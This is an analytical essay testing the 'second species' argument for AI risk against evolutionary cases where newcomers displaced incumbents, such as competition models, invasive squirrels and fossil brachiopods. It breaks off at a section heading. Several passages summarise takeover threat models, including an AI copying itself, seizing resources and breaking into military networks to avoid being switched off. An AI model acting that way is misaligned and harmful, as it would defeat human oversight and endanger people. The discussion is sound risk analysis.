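# Evolutionary Replacements Other Than the Rise of Humans as Evidence on How Incumbents Fare Against More Capable Newcomers

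## The argument from the rise of humans and the case for a larger sample

The second species argument is the claim that humans could lose control of their future to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), much as other animals lost control of theirs to humans. The evidence for it is one episode, the rise of *Homo sapiens*. Biologists and palaeontologists know of many other episodes in which a new group of organisms, the newcomer, migrated into or evolved in a place that another group, the incumbent, already occupied. Some incumbents disappeared, others kept their position for tens of millions of years, and at least one ended up living inside the newcomer's cells.

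### The second species argument

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) is an entry in a research group's catalogue of arguments that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. It reduces the reasoning to three steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. Should a "species" with better cognitive abilities than humans appear, humans would lose control over the future, and most of the future's value would go with it.
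3. AI will become that species.

The best-known version of the first step is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which says that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. Bostrom stresses that fairly minor changes in brain size and organisation since the last common ancestor with the great apes let humans think abstractly, exchange complex thoughts and build up knowledge over generations. By his account, human productive capacity in early prehistory took on the order of a million years to grow enough to keep one million more people alive at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and in the modern world economy it takes ninety minutes.

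In the second step, Bostrom compares humans to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He expects human fate to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In the passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces, Russell notes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally created the lineage leading to humans some ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. The inference is that human power comes from intelligence, so more intelligent systems would have more power. In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell traces it back to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected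 machines to take control.

Richard Ngo named the argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) and split it more finely, into four claims: (1) people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; (2) those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; (3) their goals will conflict with human ones; and (4) the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. Taking each claim as conditional on the ones before it, Ngo is most confident in the first, then the fourth, and least confident in the second. Only the fourth concerns what happens when a more capable party meets a less capable one, so it is the only one that the history of life can do much to test. Ngo adds that human success required a relentless drive to survive as well as intelligence. This matters for any comparison with biology because natural selection gives every living newcomer some such drive, while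 a machine may or may not have one.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates the argument with chimpanzees, who would have been wise, given the choice, to be careful about building humans. He calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species has limits, and intelligence may not be the best explanation of that control, since a single human without tools or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Carlsmith gives most weight to the point that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces AI. Bostrom also concedes this ("we get to make the first move"), but Carlsmith leaves open whether that control will be good enough.

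Because of these gaps, Carlsmith's report rests its case on a separate six-premise argument about the incentives to create power-seeking systems, rather than on the analogy. He put the chance of a resulting catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%. His 2024 essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other* still recommends the species comparison as an intuition pump when there is only time for two sentences, and still describes it as "very far from airtight logic". A footnote adds a missing premise, that the AIs' goals would have to conflict with human interests.

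People still use the underlying inference. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains of steps. It lists six chains, from four speakers, in which the intelligence gap alone makes AI uncontrollable.

### What one case can show

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) repeats the point about gorillas, adds tigers, and quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as saying that less intelligent things have a poor track record of controlling more intelligent ones. A claim about a track record is a claim about how often something happens, so checking it requires a set of cases. An insurer estimating how likely a house is to burn down looks at similar houses. Those houses are the reference class, the past cases that the new one seems to resemble, and the share that burn in a year is the base rate. For the second species argument, the natural reference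 class would be meetings between an incumbent and a more capable newcomer, and the base rate would be the share of those meetings that ruined the incumbent.

With only the human case in the class, the base rate could be almost anything. If that case were a randomly chosen meeting between incumbents and more capable newcomers, it would be three times as likely to show ruin in a world where such newcomers ruin incumbents 90% of the time as in one where they do so 30% of the time. Someone who began undecided between those two worlds should therefore end at three to one in favor of the first. Even that overstates the evidence, because the human case was not chosen at random. The people asking the question belong to the species that came out on top, and they would have this case before them however rare such outcomes were. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, similarly objects that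 a generally intelligent species is judging the worth of general intelligence and tends to choose measures, such as technology, that favor it.

Humans met thousands of species, but those encounters count as a single case because they all involved the same newcomer. The extinctions of the dodo, the moa and Steller's sea cow show that humans were dangerous to many kinds of animal, not how often other superior newcomers would have been. A wider sample should therefore exclude extinctions that humans caused directly. Extinctions caused by rats and snakes that people carried to islands can count as separate cases, because the animals that did the killing were not human.

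A wider sample can test two claims, and the same case can support one while weakening the other. The first claim is that superior newcomers usually ruin incumbents, whatever makes them superior. Each ruined incumbent supports this claim, which is the second step of the argument, whether the newcomer had a better brain, a better jaw or a new way of extracting energy. The other claim is that intelligence was what mattered in the human case. A brainless newcomer that wipes out its neighbours weakens the reason for singling out intelligence in the first step, because it shows that a species can overwhelm others without it. An intelligent species that overwhelms no others also weakens that reason. AI Impacts observes that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any clear sense.

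### An objection from past extinctions

The best-known appeal to the wider record comes from critics of the argument. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), an essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues dispute the idea that more intelligent species "naturally" exterminate less intelligent ones. They accept that humans have done so but know of no non-human example. As a counterexample, they cite the Late Devonian, some 370 million years ago, when land plants diversified quickly and changed the atmosphere. Many researchers regard this as one cause of a mass extinction that removed about three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

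In 2023, Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar named three ways one species has driven another extinct: competing for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming the other, and altering the climate or the other's surroundings until it can no longer live there. They argued that none of these applied to AI, because people supply its energy and chips, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate is up to humans. Before that could change, they said, society would have to pass a series of checkpoints, such as a fully automated economy or AI control over weapons of mass destruction, and people could intervene at each.

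Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply to this last part. They divide the checkpoints into those before and those after a superintelligence arrives. They consider the later ones unpromising, since a system far better than humans at planning and persuasion could acquire resources on its own, break into military networks and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off. They consider declining to build such a system more promising, but it requires developers to recognise the danger in time and to cooperate. They point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter.

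Their reply does not address the essay's history of extinctions, which is weaker than it first looks. The four researchers in AI, neuroscience and mathematics know of no non-human example, but they did not survey the record. Islands where introduced predators met defenceless birds would be an obvious place to start. The Devonian case counts strongly against the idea that intelligence is necessary for ruin, but it gives incumbents no comfort. If plants did what the essay describes, a newcomer with no brain and no aims destroyed most species on Earth as a side effect of growing. The three routes are still a useful checklist because they describe what happens to the incumbent, whatever made the newcomer powerful.

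### Species, clades and fossils

The Devonian example also mixes two units, species and large groups of species. Plants and their victims were both huge groups, so the event is a poor match for one species driving out another. Among living animals, a species is roughly a set of populations that breed with one another. Natural selection acts within a species. Individuals whose inherited traits help them leave more offspring pass those traits on, and the traits become common. When populations stop interbreeding for long enough, they become separate species. An ancestor and all its descendants form a clade, such as the mammals. Fossils don't show which populations interbred, so palaeontologists tell species apart by the shape of shells, bones and teeth. In large surveys they often count genera, which are groups of closely related species.

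Comparing how long a whole clade and a single species have lasted is misleading. Klotz, who doubts that general intelligence helps a species to last, observes that horseshoe crabs have persisted for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*. But the horseshoe crab figure covers *Limulus* and its relatives. Mammals, a clade that includes humans, go back roughly 200 million years, so comparing clade with clade reduces the ratio to a little over 2. Klotz is still right that a lineage can last a very long time without being clever.

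Palaeontologists follow a clade through time by noting the oldest and youngest known fossils of each species or genus and counting how many were alive in each interval. That count depends on the origination rate, which is how often new species or genera appear per unit of time, and the extinction rate, which is how often existing ones disappear. A clade of 100 genera that gains ten and loses ten every million years stays at 100. If it gains only five while still losing ten, it falls to 95 after a million years, although its genera are dying out no faster than before. A newcomer could therefore shrink an incumbent clade without driving any existing species extinct, by taking the openings in which new species would have formed.

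Geologists divide the past 540 million years into about a hundred stages, which average a little over five million years each, and global surveys often pool them into blocks of around ten million. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 6% of the length of an average stage. Cores of deep-sea mud can separate samples of plankton by a few thousand years, but most land animals have no comparable record. The youngest known fossil of a rare animal is also usually older than the last living one, so a sudden die-off can look gradual. When one group rises and another falls within the same block, the newcomer may have driven the incumbent out, or it may have arrived a million years after something else drove the incumbent out.

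### Four outcomes for an incumbent

What counts as losing also matters. Extinction means the last member of the group has died and left no descendants. Decline means fewer individuals, fewer species or a smaller range. An incumbent can also lose its dominance but survive, sometimes in good numbers, while another group takes the larger share of resources or decides what happens to the incumbent. Or it can be absorbed, which means it merges with the newcomer and no longer exists separately.

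Writers on AI variously describe the danger as extinction or loss of control. Gorillas have declined and lost control of their future, but they are not extinct, and Russell's gorilla problem is about supremacy and autonomy. Carlsmith's argument likewise ends in the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Swoboda and colleagues, by contrast, propose to treat existential risk primarily as the risk of human extinction. Evidence that incumbents seldom go extinct would be good news under their definition but would barely affect Carlsmith's argument.

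Whether a group counts as successful can depend heavily on the measure, as the nautiloids, shelled relatives of squid, show. Klotz lists them among life's successes because their fossil record runs back about 500 million years. Klotz prefers persistence as a measure because it does not favour clever species, and mentions range, total biomass, diversity and ecological impact as alternatives. Nautiloids were among the largest predators in the seas of the Ordovician period, some 450 million years ago, and fewer than a dozen species remain. They have done very well by the measure of persistence, but they lost their standing in diversity and ecological impact long ago.

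Absorption is the hardest of the four to score. AI Impacts quotes a 2017 passage in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a merge between humans and machines was "probably our best-case scenario", since two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. The rise of humans included a partial merger. Neanderthals died out as a separate population after modern humans spread into Europe and Asia, but the two had interbred, and people whose ancestors lived outside Africa still carry roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA.

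## Niche overlap and competitive exclusion

Whether an incumbent dies out or only declines depends on how much more capable the newcomer is and how much the two species' needs overlap. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently developed the standard model of this in the 1920s, using equations for populations that limit each other's growth.

### When a rare species can increase

With the incumbent as species 1 and the newcomer as species 2, the equations are:

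dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − α₂₁N₁ − α₂₂N₂)

N is the number of individuals in an area, and r is how fast the population grows when it has plenty of room. Each α measures how much one individual slows a population's growth. The first subscript is the species whose growth is slowed, and the second is the species slowing it. So α₁₂ is how much each newcomer slows the incumbent population's growth, and α₁₁ is how much each incumbent slows it, for instance by eating food that other incumbents would have eaten.

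When the incumbent is alone, its population grows until the bracket in its equation reaches zero, at N₁ = 1/α₁₁. If a few newcomers then arrive, too few to affect either population's growth rate, they grow at a rate of r₂(1 − α₂₁/α₁₁) per head. This rate is positive only if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁, so the newcomer can establish itself if incumbents hold one another back more than they hold back newcomers. If instead the newcomer has settled at 1/α₂₂ and only a few incumbents are left, the incumbents grow at a rate of r₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂) per head, and they recover if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂.

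If both species pass, they coexist, because whichever becomes scarce starts to increase again. If only the newcomer passes, it spreads until the incumbent is gone, which ecologists call competitive exclusion. If only the incumbent passes, the newcomer never establishes itself. If neither passes, whichever species was there first stays, which is the simplest form of incumbency advantage. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't affect which species passes, so in this model breeding faster only brings the result sooner.

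The ecologist Peter Chesson rewrote the two conditions so that the newcomer's superiority and its similarity to the incumbent appear as separate numbers. As Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, sets it out, the harm a rival does, relative to the harm it does to itself, equals ρ multiplied by the ratio of the rival's fitness to one's own. Niche overlap, ρ, is 0 when the species do not affect each other and 1 when they use resources in exactly the same way. For the incumbent this gives α₁₂/α₂₂ = ρκ₂/κ₁, where κ is fitness, and for the newcomer α₂₁/α₁₁ = ρκ₁/κ₂. Both must be below 1 for coexistence, so the condition is:

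ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Fitness (κ) here is a property of a whole species and is narrower than general capability. In the model Chesson uses, it is the amount of food a species could harvest from an untouched supply minus the amount it needs to maintain itself, with the difference divided by how sensitive its growth is to changes in supply. A species can therefore become fitter by needing less food. A large brain raises the amount of food an animal needs, so it increases κ only if the extra food it helps the animal harvest exceeds the extra food it requires.

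### A newcomer three times as fit

Suppose each species limits itself with a strength of 1, so that either would reach an abundance of 1 on its own. If the newcomer is three times as fit and their niche overlap is 0.2, the newcomer's effect on the incumbent is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the incumbent's effect on the newcomer is 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.067. Both effects are below 1, so both species survive. Their abundances settle where N₁ + 0.6N₂ = 1 and 0.067N₁ + N₂ = 1, which leaves the incumbent at 0.4/0.96, or about 42% of its former abundance, and the newcomer at about 97% of the abundance it would reach alone.

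Raising the overlap to 0.5 takes the effect on the incumbent to 1.5, and the incumbent disappears. The newcomer is no fitter than before.

| Overlap (ρ) | Effect on incumbent | Effect on newcomer | Incumbent's final abundance | Newcomer's final abundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.033 | 71% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.067 | 42% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 11% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 0% | 100% |

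A newcomer k times as fit as the incumbent excludes it once their niche overlap exceeds 1/k. That threshold is one third for a newcomer three times as fit and 1% for one a hundred times as fit. Small niche differences that protect an incumbent against a slightly fitter newcomer therefore do very little against an enormously fitter one.

An incumbent can survive without staying dominant. Ecologists would describe all of the first three rows of the table as stable coexistence, although the incumbent in the third row has lost almost nine-tenths of its numbers. If we argued from this condition alone that humans could coexist with a more capable newcomer, we still would not know which of those rows they would end up in. The equations also do not represent one species deciding what happens to another, as humans now do with gorillas.

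### Gause's cultures and the paradox of the plankton

The Russian biologist Georgy Gause tested the equations in the early 1930s on yeasts and on *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism. *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum* each flourished alone on a regular ration of bacteria. When Gause put them in the same tube, *P. aurelia* persisted and *P. caudatum* died out. But *P. caudatum* survived alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed mostly on yeast at the bottom of the tube while *P. caudatum* fed on bacteria suspended above it.

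These cultures are the classic evidence that overlap decides the outcome, since the same species lived or died depending on where its rival fed. They were also close to ideal for exclusion, because a tube has no predators or seasons and the losing species cannot move elsewhere. *Moving beyond the "Diversity Paradox"* (Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley, 2022) traces how a result from such simple settings became a default expectation for nature. In 1960 the ecologist Garrett Hardin popularised it as the competitive exclusion principle and concluded that "every instance of apparent coexistence must be accounted for".

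A year later G. Evelyn Hutchinson described a problem for competitive exclusion, which he called the paradox of the plankton. Many species of microscopic algae live together in the same stirred surface water, and nearly all of them need light and the same few dissolved nutrients. Simple resource models allow about as many species as there are scarce resources, but a lake can hold far more. Hutchinson's main explanation was that conditions in a lake change with the weather and seasons, so the species that is winning in May may be losing by July, before it has eliminated its rivals.

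Francisco Ayala's 1969 experiments with fruit flies raised a more direct difficulty. Two competing species persisted together in the laboratory, although the competition coefficients he measured failed the conditions for stable coexistence. Ayala and Michael Gilpin later found that the flies fitted equations in which growth does not fall in a straight line as crowding increases. This preserved the general idea of competition but meant giving up the simplest equations, which is a reason to treat the percentages in the table above as illustrations.

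### Does exclusion happen outside the laboratory?

Freitas-Groff notes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a survey of reference classes for AI risk, that competitive exclusion resembles the argument that humans and human-derived artificial general intelligence cannot coexist because they are too similar. In the same footnote, Freitas-Groff adds that the principle "appears not to have much empirical support".

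Field measurements give this charge some support. For their 2018 paper *Competition and coexistence in plant communities*, Adler, Smull and colleagues screened more than 5,400 publications on land plants and found 39 studies that had measured how strongly plants limit their own species and others. Across 136 estimates, the average overlap was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.42, and 77% of the estimates were below 1. At an overlap of 0.21, a newcomer would have to be nearly five times as fit as the incumbent to exclude it. In roughly 30% of their wider set of comparisons, plants helped the other species while hindering their own.

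However, most of those plants were already living together. Pairs with a high overlap may have excluded each other long ago, leaving only the compatible ones for ecologists to measure, an effect known as the ghost of competition past. Adler and colleagues raise this possibility and expect stronger competition after a new species colonises. They found a higher average overlap, 0.37, in experiments, which put plants together at densities that might not last in the wild. A separate study of 97 pairs of Californian annuals, which they discuss but did not include, gave an average of 0.85, at which a fitness advantage of about 18% is enough for exclusion. The experimental figures, which imply that exclusion is easier, are probably the better guide to how an incumbent would fare against a newcomer.

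Buche, Spaak and colleagues (2022), in *Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups*, used 29 datasets to compare 953 pairs of species on a common scale. The datasets covered phytoplankton, bacteria and yeast, and annual and perennial plants. Their measure of niche difference corresponds to 1 − ρ in the Lotka–Volterra model, where ρ is niche overlap. The median niche difference was 0.864 among pairs predicted to coexist and 0.019 among pairs predicted to end in exclusion, which means overlaps of roughly 0.14 and 0.98. Fitness differences were similar in the two groups. Converted to ratios, the fitter species was typically about 1.6 times as fit as its competitor in pairs predicted to coexist and 1.7 times as fit in pairs predicted to end in exclusion.

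The data do not show whether niche differences would protect incumbents from a far superior newcomer. Fitness differences in the sample were typically modest, and most of the species came from the same localities. Buche and colleagues note that studies of species with no shared history found a stronger influence of fitness differences. They also predicted each outcome from the niche and fitness measurements, which usually came from short experiments. Their result therefore shows which of the two quantities varies more between the groups, but it does not independently test whether exclusion follows.

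Simha and colleagues found that ecologists using these methods often predict exclusion for species that live side by side. In the studies they sampled, an average of 41% of tested pairs were judged able to coexist, and the most common share was zero. They take this as a sign that the methods are geared toward detecting exclusion and miss much of what keeps communities together. A one-year experiment in small plots will miss any benefit a species gets from a wetter year or a different patch of soil. Some of the predictions may also be correct, with exclusion happening too slowly for anyone to have seen it completed.

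Simha and colleagues accept that exclusion is "analytically true" of species with identical requirements but object to treating it as the normal outcome. That seems about right. Competitive exclusion is a poor forecast for any two species that share a habitat, but Gause's cultures and some well-documented invasions support the conditional claim that a fitter species removes another when their niches overlap enough. Freitas-Groff also counts the scarcity of extinctions caused by newly evolved intelligent species as some evidence against the principle, but exclusion is usually local, and a species can vanish from a culture tube, a wood or most of a country and still be common elsewhere.

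### Red and grey squirrels

Red squirrels have disappeared from most of England and Wales since people began introducing grey squirrels from North America in 1876, though reds remain widespread across Europe and northern Asia. The two species eat similar tree seeds in similar woodland, so competition for food was the obvious explanation. In the 1980s biologists identified another possible cause, squirrelpox, a virus that kills most infected red squirrels within about two weeks but leaves greys with antibodies and no visible illness.

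Rushton, Lurz and colleagues (2005), in *Disease threats posed by alien species*, tracked red and grey squirrels in Cumbria, north-west England, from 1993 to 2003. They combined museum records, public sightings and post-mortems into yearly maps of two-kilometre squares. The greys' range grew by about 119 square kilometres a year. The reds' range held steady until 1997 and then shrank sharply, for an average loss of 76 square kilometres a year. The two species typically shared a square for only three or four years before the reds disappeared from it.

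Rushton and colleagues found that red squirrels declined 17 to 25 times faster in Cumbria and Norfolk, where grey squirrels carried the virus, than in Scotland and Italy, where they did not. They also simulated individual squirrels, with the two species affecting each other only through infection. The simulation reproduced the overlap of three to four years without any competition for food.

The virus almost certainly sped up the replacement, but the ratio of 17 to 25 may overstate its share, because the four regions also differ in other ways, such as their woodland. According to *A discrete model for the growth and spread of the Scottish populations*, a modelling paper on red and grey squirrels, greys can exclude reds where broadleaved trees dominate, while the two can coexist for long periods in conifer forests. Reds also lost ground to greys in places without the virus, so greys can apparently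 replace them through competition too, but much more slowly.

In Lotka–Volterra terms, the virus raises the harm each grey squirrel does to reds without raising the harm greys do to one another. That increases both the niche overlap and the greys' fitness advantage. Some of the greys' superiority is therefore tolerance of a disease rather than greater skill at finding food or a better brain. White, Bell and colleagues (2015) report growing evidence that disease helps invaders in a wide range of animals and plants. Such cases matter to the second species argument because they weaken the presumption that a newcomer's most obvious ability is what defeats the incumbent.

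An invasion can also be hard to reverse. In the Cumbrian simulation, saving the red squirrels required an effective kill of more than 60% of grey squirrels throughout the habitat every year.

### What the equations leave out

The Lotka–Volterra model treats every α as fixed, but evolution can change them. Large ground finches began breeding on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major in 1982, where medium ground finches already lived. During a drought about two decades later, the newcomers ate most of the large seeds, and medium ground finches with big beaks were more likely to starve than those with smaller ones. The next generation of medium ground finches had smaller beaks, better suited to the seeds the newcomers didn't eat. Natural selection had reduced the niche overlap, which was possible only because the incumbent population had enough variation and enough survivors.

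Changing weather can also protect an incumbent. If two plants do well in different years and their seeds survive in the soil, each can get through its bad years on seed from its good ones. Chesson's wider theory covers this, but Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, stress that it assumes small fluctuations around stable average conditions and works poorly for complex dynamics and large numbers of species. A newcomer whose abilities keep improving does not fit the assumption of stable conditions, because the incumbent's good years may never return.

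The recovery test misses some risks to small populations. *Does deterministic coexistence theory matter in a finite world (2022)* notes that passing the test guarantees indefinite coexistence only if a species does not do worse simply because it is rare. Animals that hunt in groups, or that struggle to find mates when scattered, often do worse when rare. The equations also allow fractions of an individual, whereas a real population of twenty can die out in one bad winter even if its expected growth is positive. An incumbent reduced to 11% of its former abundance is at greater risk from both problems than "stable coexistence" suggests.

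A newcomer may also widen its own niche. In the worked example, increasing the overlap from 0.2 to 0.5 was enough to drive a reduced incumbent extinct. A species can make that change within a few generations by learning to eat new foods or live in new habitats, and we could not predict it from the incumbent's earlier survival. This possibility is a gap in the reassurance that Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues draw from AI's dependence on people for energy and chips. Humans and machines now have rather different needs, but the overlap would grow if machines began to obtain land, water and power for themselves.

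Some researchers have begun to apply ecological models to AI. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derive three indicators of risk from population and ecosystem models and propose them as aids to AI governance. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, drop the assumption that humans and AI only compete. In their model, some AI systems use some of their resources to help humans, and others use everything to copy themselves. Systems that share software can all fail at once, and humans choose which ones to restore. If people reliably restore the helpful systems, natural selection can favor helpfulness even though it slows a system's immediate growth.

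Lo and Zhao find that selection may favor some helpfulness, but still too little to keep the human population from shrinking. If AI cannot repair itself, a shrinking human population restores fewer failed systems, so AI becomes scarcer and does less harm, and under the model's assumptions human numbers never reach zero. Once AI can recover and grow without human help, humans lose this protection, and their decline can reinforce itself until nobody is left.

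## Testing whether one group drove out another in the fossil record

Biologists could track the retreat of Cumbria's red squirrels year by year and test dead ones for a virus, but for a replacement that took ten million years, palaeontologists have only the dates, places and shapes of fossils. From these they try to work out whether one group pushed out another or merely outlasted it. Only competitive replacement, in which the newcomer takes over by causing the incumbent's decline, supports the claim that superior newcomers ruin incumbents. In opportunistic replacement, the newcomer takes over after something else has removed the incumbent, as mammals did after the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous.

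### What each explanation predicts

If a newcomer clade slowly outcompetes an incumbent over millions of years, the incumbent should lose genera while the newcomer gains them. Palaeontologists call this pattern the double wedge because, if we draw each clade as a shape whose width is the number of genera alive, one wedge tapers as the other widens.

Competition can also be milder. In interference, one clade lowers another's origination rate or raises its extinction rate without necessarily shrinking it. An incumbent that does this to a newcomer has an incumbency advantage at the scale of whole clades, and the newcomer stays scarce until the incumbent declines for some other reason. In a mass extinction, by contrast, the incumbent's numbers usually hold steady until they crash abruptly, and the newcomer expands only afterwards.

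The double wedge is better at ruling out competition than at establishing it. If the incumbent had already gone when the newcomer began to multiply, or kept its numbers while the newcomer multiplied, slow competitive pressure did not remove it. But a cooling climate can also produce a double wedge by favouring one clade and harming the other, and so can chance, even in clades that lived on different continents. Plotting two clades as percentages of their combined total produces one automatically, because one share can't rise without the other falling. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* (2020), a paper on fossil dogs, therefore requires separate evidence that the animals had similar enough bodies to use the same resources.

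The absence of a double wedge counts against slow competition but not against fast competition. A newcomer that replaced the incumbent within one ten-million-year block of the record would leave a sudden step on the graph, much as a mass extinction does.

### Benton's survey of tetrapod families

For much of the twentieth century, palaeontologists assumed without testing that competition had caused many large replacements. In *Replacement events among tetrapods* (1992), Michael Benton and Glenn Storrs complained that "expectations of progress and competitive advantage" had coloured the interpretations. They sorted the families of tetrapods, the four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants, from the Devonian to the present by body size, diet, habitat and region. They then checked whether each new family had overlapped in time with, or closely followed, an older family that could have competed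 with it. They regarded this as the minimum requirement for any claim of competition.

Only about 5% of cases met the test for one group driving out another. One involved rodents and multituberculates, a group of rodent-like mammals that lived alongside the dinosaurs and outlasted them. Another involved two groups of marine reptiles, the mosasaurs and the ichthyosaurs. Most new families had appeared in combinations of diet and habitat that no potential competitor occupied.

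The 5% figure could overstate how often newcomers harmed incumbents, because two families can share a habitat and a diet without one harming the other. But it could be too low, because dividing habitats and diets more finely makes each family seem to have fewer competitors, and the count could miss a newcomer that took an incumbent's food from a slightly different habitat. The figure is also a share of newcomers, most of which apparently never met an incumbent in their niche. The second species argument depends instead on the risk to an incumbent that does meet a superior rival, which could be much higher.

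### How birth–death models work

Surveys of this kind take the dates of the oldest and youngest known fossils at face value. Newer tests use birth–death models, which treat the origin of a species as a birth and its extinction as a death. One widely used program, PyRate, estimates the lifespans, the rates and the chance of preservation together, as its developers at the University of Lausanne describe it. Silvestro, Pires and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian estimation of multiple clade competition from fossil data*, set out the version that tests for competition. In simplified form it has four steps:

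1. **Estimate the true lifespans.** If a species leaves one known fossil per million years on average, its youngest fossil will typically be about a million years older than its extinction. The program infers the rate of preservation from the spacing of the finds and extends each lifespan accordingly, giving a range of plausible dates.
2. **Estimate the rates.** Within a window of time, the likelihood of the observed history is proportional to λᴮμᴰe^(−(λ+μ)S). Here λ is the origination rate, μ the extinction rate, B and D the numbers of originations and extinctions, and S the total time that all the species lived. The best single estimates are B/S for origination and D/S for extinction. Twenty originations and ten extinctions in 200 million species-years give rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per species per million years.
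3. **Let the clades affect one another.** The origination rate of clade i becomes λᵢ(1 − Σgᵢⱼδⱼ), with a floor of zero, where δⱼ is the number of species in clade j at the time and gᵢⱼ is the harm each of them does to clade i. With a baseline rate of 0.1, ten rival species and a g of 0.02, origination falls to 0.08. Competition raises the extinction rate in a similar way. The effect of cats on dogs and the effect of dogs on cats are separate numbers, so the model can represent one-sided competition.
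4. **Filter out the noise.** With many clades, some will rise and fall together by accident. The statistical method pulls every g towards zero unless the fossils give strong support for a different value.

Silvestro, Pires and colleagues tested the method on 1,800 simulated datasets in which they knew whether one clade affected another. When one clade suppressed another, the newer version of the method detected the effect 79% of the time in sets of five clades and 48% of the time in sets of twenty. When rates shifted at random and no clade affected any other, it falsely detected an effect in 15–18% of tests with five clades and 6–7% with twenty. The method did worse when the two clades had overlapped only briefly. If an incumbent had shut a newcomer out completely until the incumbent went extinct, the method would probably detect nothing.

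So a negative result from a crowded dataset is weak evidence against competition, and a single positive result may well be an accident.

### Brachiopods and bivalves

Brachiopods are two-shelled, filter-feeding sea animals that resemble clams but are not closely related to them. They were among the most common animals on the seabed before the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago, but bivalves (clams, mussels, oysters and their relatives) greatly outnumber them today. Because the two groups feed in similar ways in similar places, generations of palaeontologists treated this change as a textbook case of one group outcompeting and replacing another.

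Stephen Jay Gould and C. Bradford Calloway challenged that view in 1980. They called brachiopods and clams "ships that pass in the night" and attributed the switch to the end-Permian extinction, which "affected brachiopods profoundly and clams relatively little" (quoted in Extinct's *Ships that pass in the Night*, 2023). Jack Sepkoski later defended competition as the explanation, using a pair of linked growth equations similar to the Lotka–Volterra equations but with numbers of genera instead of individuals.

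In 2015 Lee Hsiang Liow and colleagues produced the strongest evidence for an interaction between brachiopods and bivalves. They compared the two clades' origination and extinction rates over nearly 500 million years and found that brachiopods originated faster when bivalve extinction rose. Fraser, Soul and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Biotic Interactions in Deep Time*, interpret this as competitive release, meaning that brachiopods expanded when pressure from bivalves eased. They add that climate had no statistically significant relationship with either clade's origination rate.

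Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, ran PyRate on about 179,000 bivalve and 153,000 brachiopod fossil occurrences. They corrected the names and dates for the Permian to the Jurassic, the interval that matters most. At the end of the Permian, the brachiopods' extinction rate was almost double the bivalves', and several brachiopod orders disappeared. The orders that survived or arose afterwards did not keep declining, and their diversity had returned to its Permian level by the Middle to Late Jurassic, although bivalves were by then abundant on the seabed. The earlier history also did not match Sepkoski's equations, which require brachiopods to have been declining well before the extinction.

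Guo and colleagues found that brachiopods originated more slowly when there were many bivalve genera, but so did bivalves. After a mass extinction there are few genera of anything and new ones appear quickly, so two clades recovering from the same disaster will seem to suppress each other. The relationship vanished in stretches without a mass extinction. The correlation was strongest for burrowing bivalves, although surface-dwelling bivalves should have been closer competitors because most brachiopods also live on the surface. Guo and colleagues apply the same objection about recovery to Liow's result, since a rise in brachiopod extinction also preceded a rise in brachiopod origination in that analysis.

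The two clades differed more clearly in their response to temperature. The sea became extremely hot after the extinction, and the bivalves diversified at once, while the brachiopods diversified only after it cooled, about two million years later. On this account, bivalves were better at surviving heat, and they would have had that advantage even if they had never encountered brachiopods.

This is good evidence that bivalves didn't cause the collapse, but weaker evidence about what followed. Much of today's enormous gap between the two groups opened in the Cretaceous and Cenozoic, when bivalves multiplied and brachiopods did not. Guo and colleagues tested for competition only up to the end of the Jurassic, so they leave open what held the brachiopods back after that.

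### Bryozoans

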